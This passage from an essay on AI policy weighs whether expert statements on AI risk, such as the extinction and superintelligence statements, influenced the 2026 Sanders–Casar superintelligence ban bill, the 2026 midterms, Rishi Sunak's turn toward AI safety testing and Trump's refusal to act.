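Scientists had also made a similar proposal in September 2024, in a statement that encouraged countries to set up authorities to respond to AI incidents (Fortune, 2024). Scientists were still asking for much the same thing two years later, when there were real incidents to respond to.

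### The superintelligence bill and the midterm elections

In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill to ban superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits. The signatories of the superintelligence statement had also called for a prohibition eleven months earlier, but a conditional one. The magazine Reason (November 2026) objects that the bill would criminalise AI that people already use.

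The similar aim is not enough to show that the sponsors took the idea from the statement. Sanders had other sources, and had discussed AI in public with Hinton, one of the statement's signatories, in November 2025. A quotation from the statement in the bill's findings, or an account by the sponsors or their staff, would be better evidence. The bill's sponsors are also less politically diverse than the signatories. Sanders and Casar are both on the left, while CyberScoop lists both Steve Bannon, Trump's former strategist, and Susan Rice, national security adviser under President Obama, among the signatories.

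Democrats won both houses of Congress in November. *The 2026 Midterms and AI*, by the law firm WilmerHale (November 2026), reports that candidates of both parties campaigned on job losses, children's use of chatbots and electricity bills that voters blamed on data centres. The extinction statement and *Pacing the Frontier* concerned different dangers. Transformer's *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (November 2026) judges that AI probably decided few votes outside some local races and ballot measures. It also considers strong AI legislation much more likely now, though Trump would still have to sign it. Neither analysis gives a reason to credit expert letters with the result.

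### Cover for decisions already made

One sceptical view is that officials decide what they want, then quote whichever experts support it. The European Parliament wanted a ban on autonomous weapons before the researchers wrote their letter, the AI Act had been proposed two years before the pause letter appeared, and Solomon had proposed his board before the scientists proposed theirs. In California, Newsom would have had famous scientists on his side whether he signed or vetoed SB 1047.

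The usual reply is that statements widen the range of what officials can propose. Before 2023, a prime minister who spoke of human extinction from AI risked looking foolish. By autumn 2023, Sunak and von der Leyen could raise the subject by quoting hundreds of researchers and the heads of the leading companies. The political scientist John Kingdon argued in 1984 that a policy has its best chance when officials recognise a problem, have a proposal ready and find the politics favourable at the same time. On his account, signatories can keep a proposal in circulation for years until an event such as the Hugging Face attack makes officials want one.

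These views are less opposed than they seem, because political cover can affect what governments do. A minister who privately wants to test AI models but fears ridicule may act only when there is a respectable statement to quote. The minister already had the idea, but without the statement there might be no tests. To tell whether a statement had this effect or was quoted without affecting the decision, a historian would need to know whether the official had held back before it and why.

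Rishi Sunak is the best candidate for a leader whose position the statements changed. In March 2023 his government planned to leave AI mostly to existing regulators. By November he had founded an institute to test the most dangerous models and persuaded China to sign a declaration about them. The extinction statement may explain the change, but so may GPT-4 and his meeting with the heads of the AI companies. The range of acceptable positions had widened enough for him to talk about extinction, but he still chose not to legislate.

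Trump's refusal is hard to explain on either view alone. The employees had made it politically easier for him to take a very modest step, supporting research into tools that might never be used, and company heads had made it respectable to discuss a slowdown. He wanted to do neither. His officials accepted reviews and audits, which the companies could present as voluntary, and let the companies set the pace of development.
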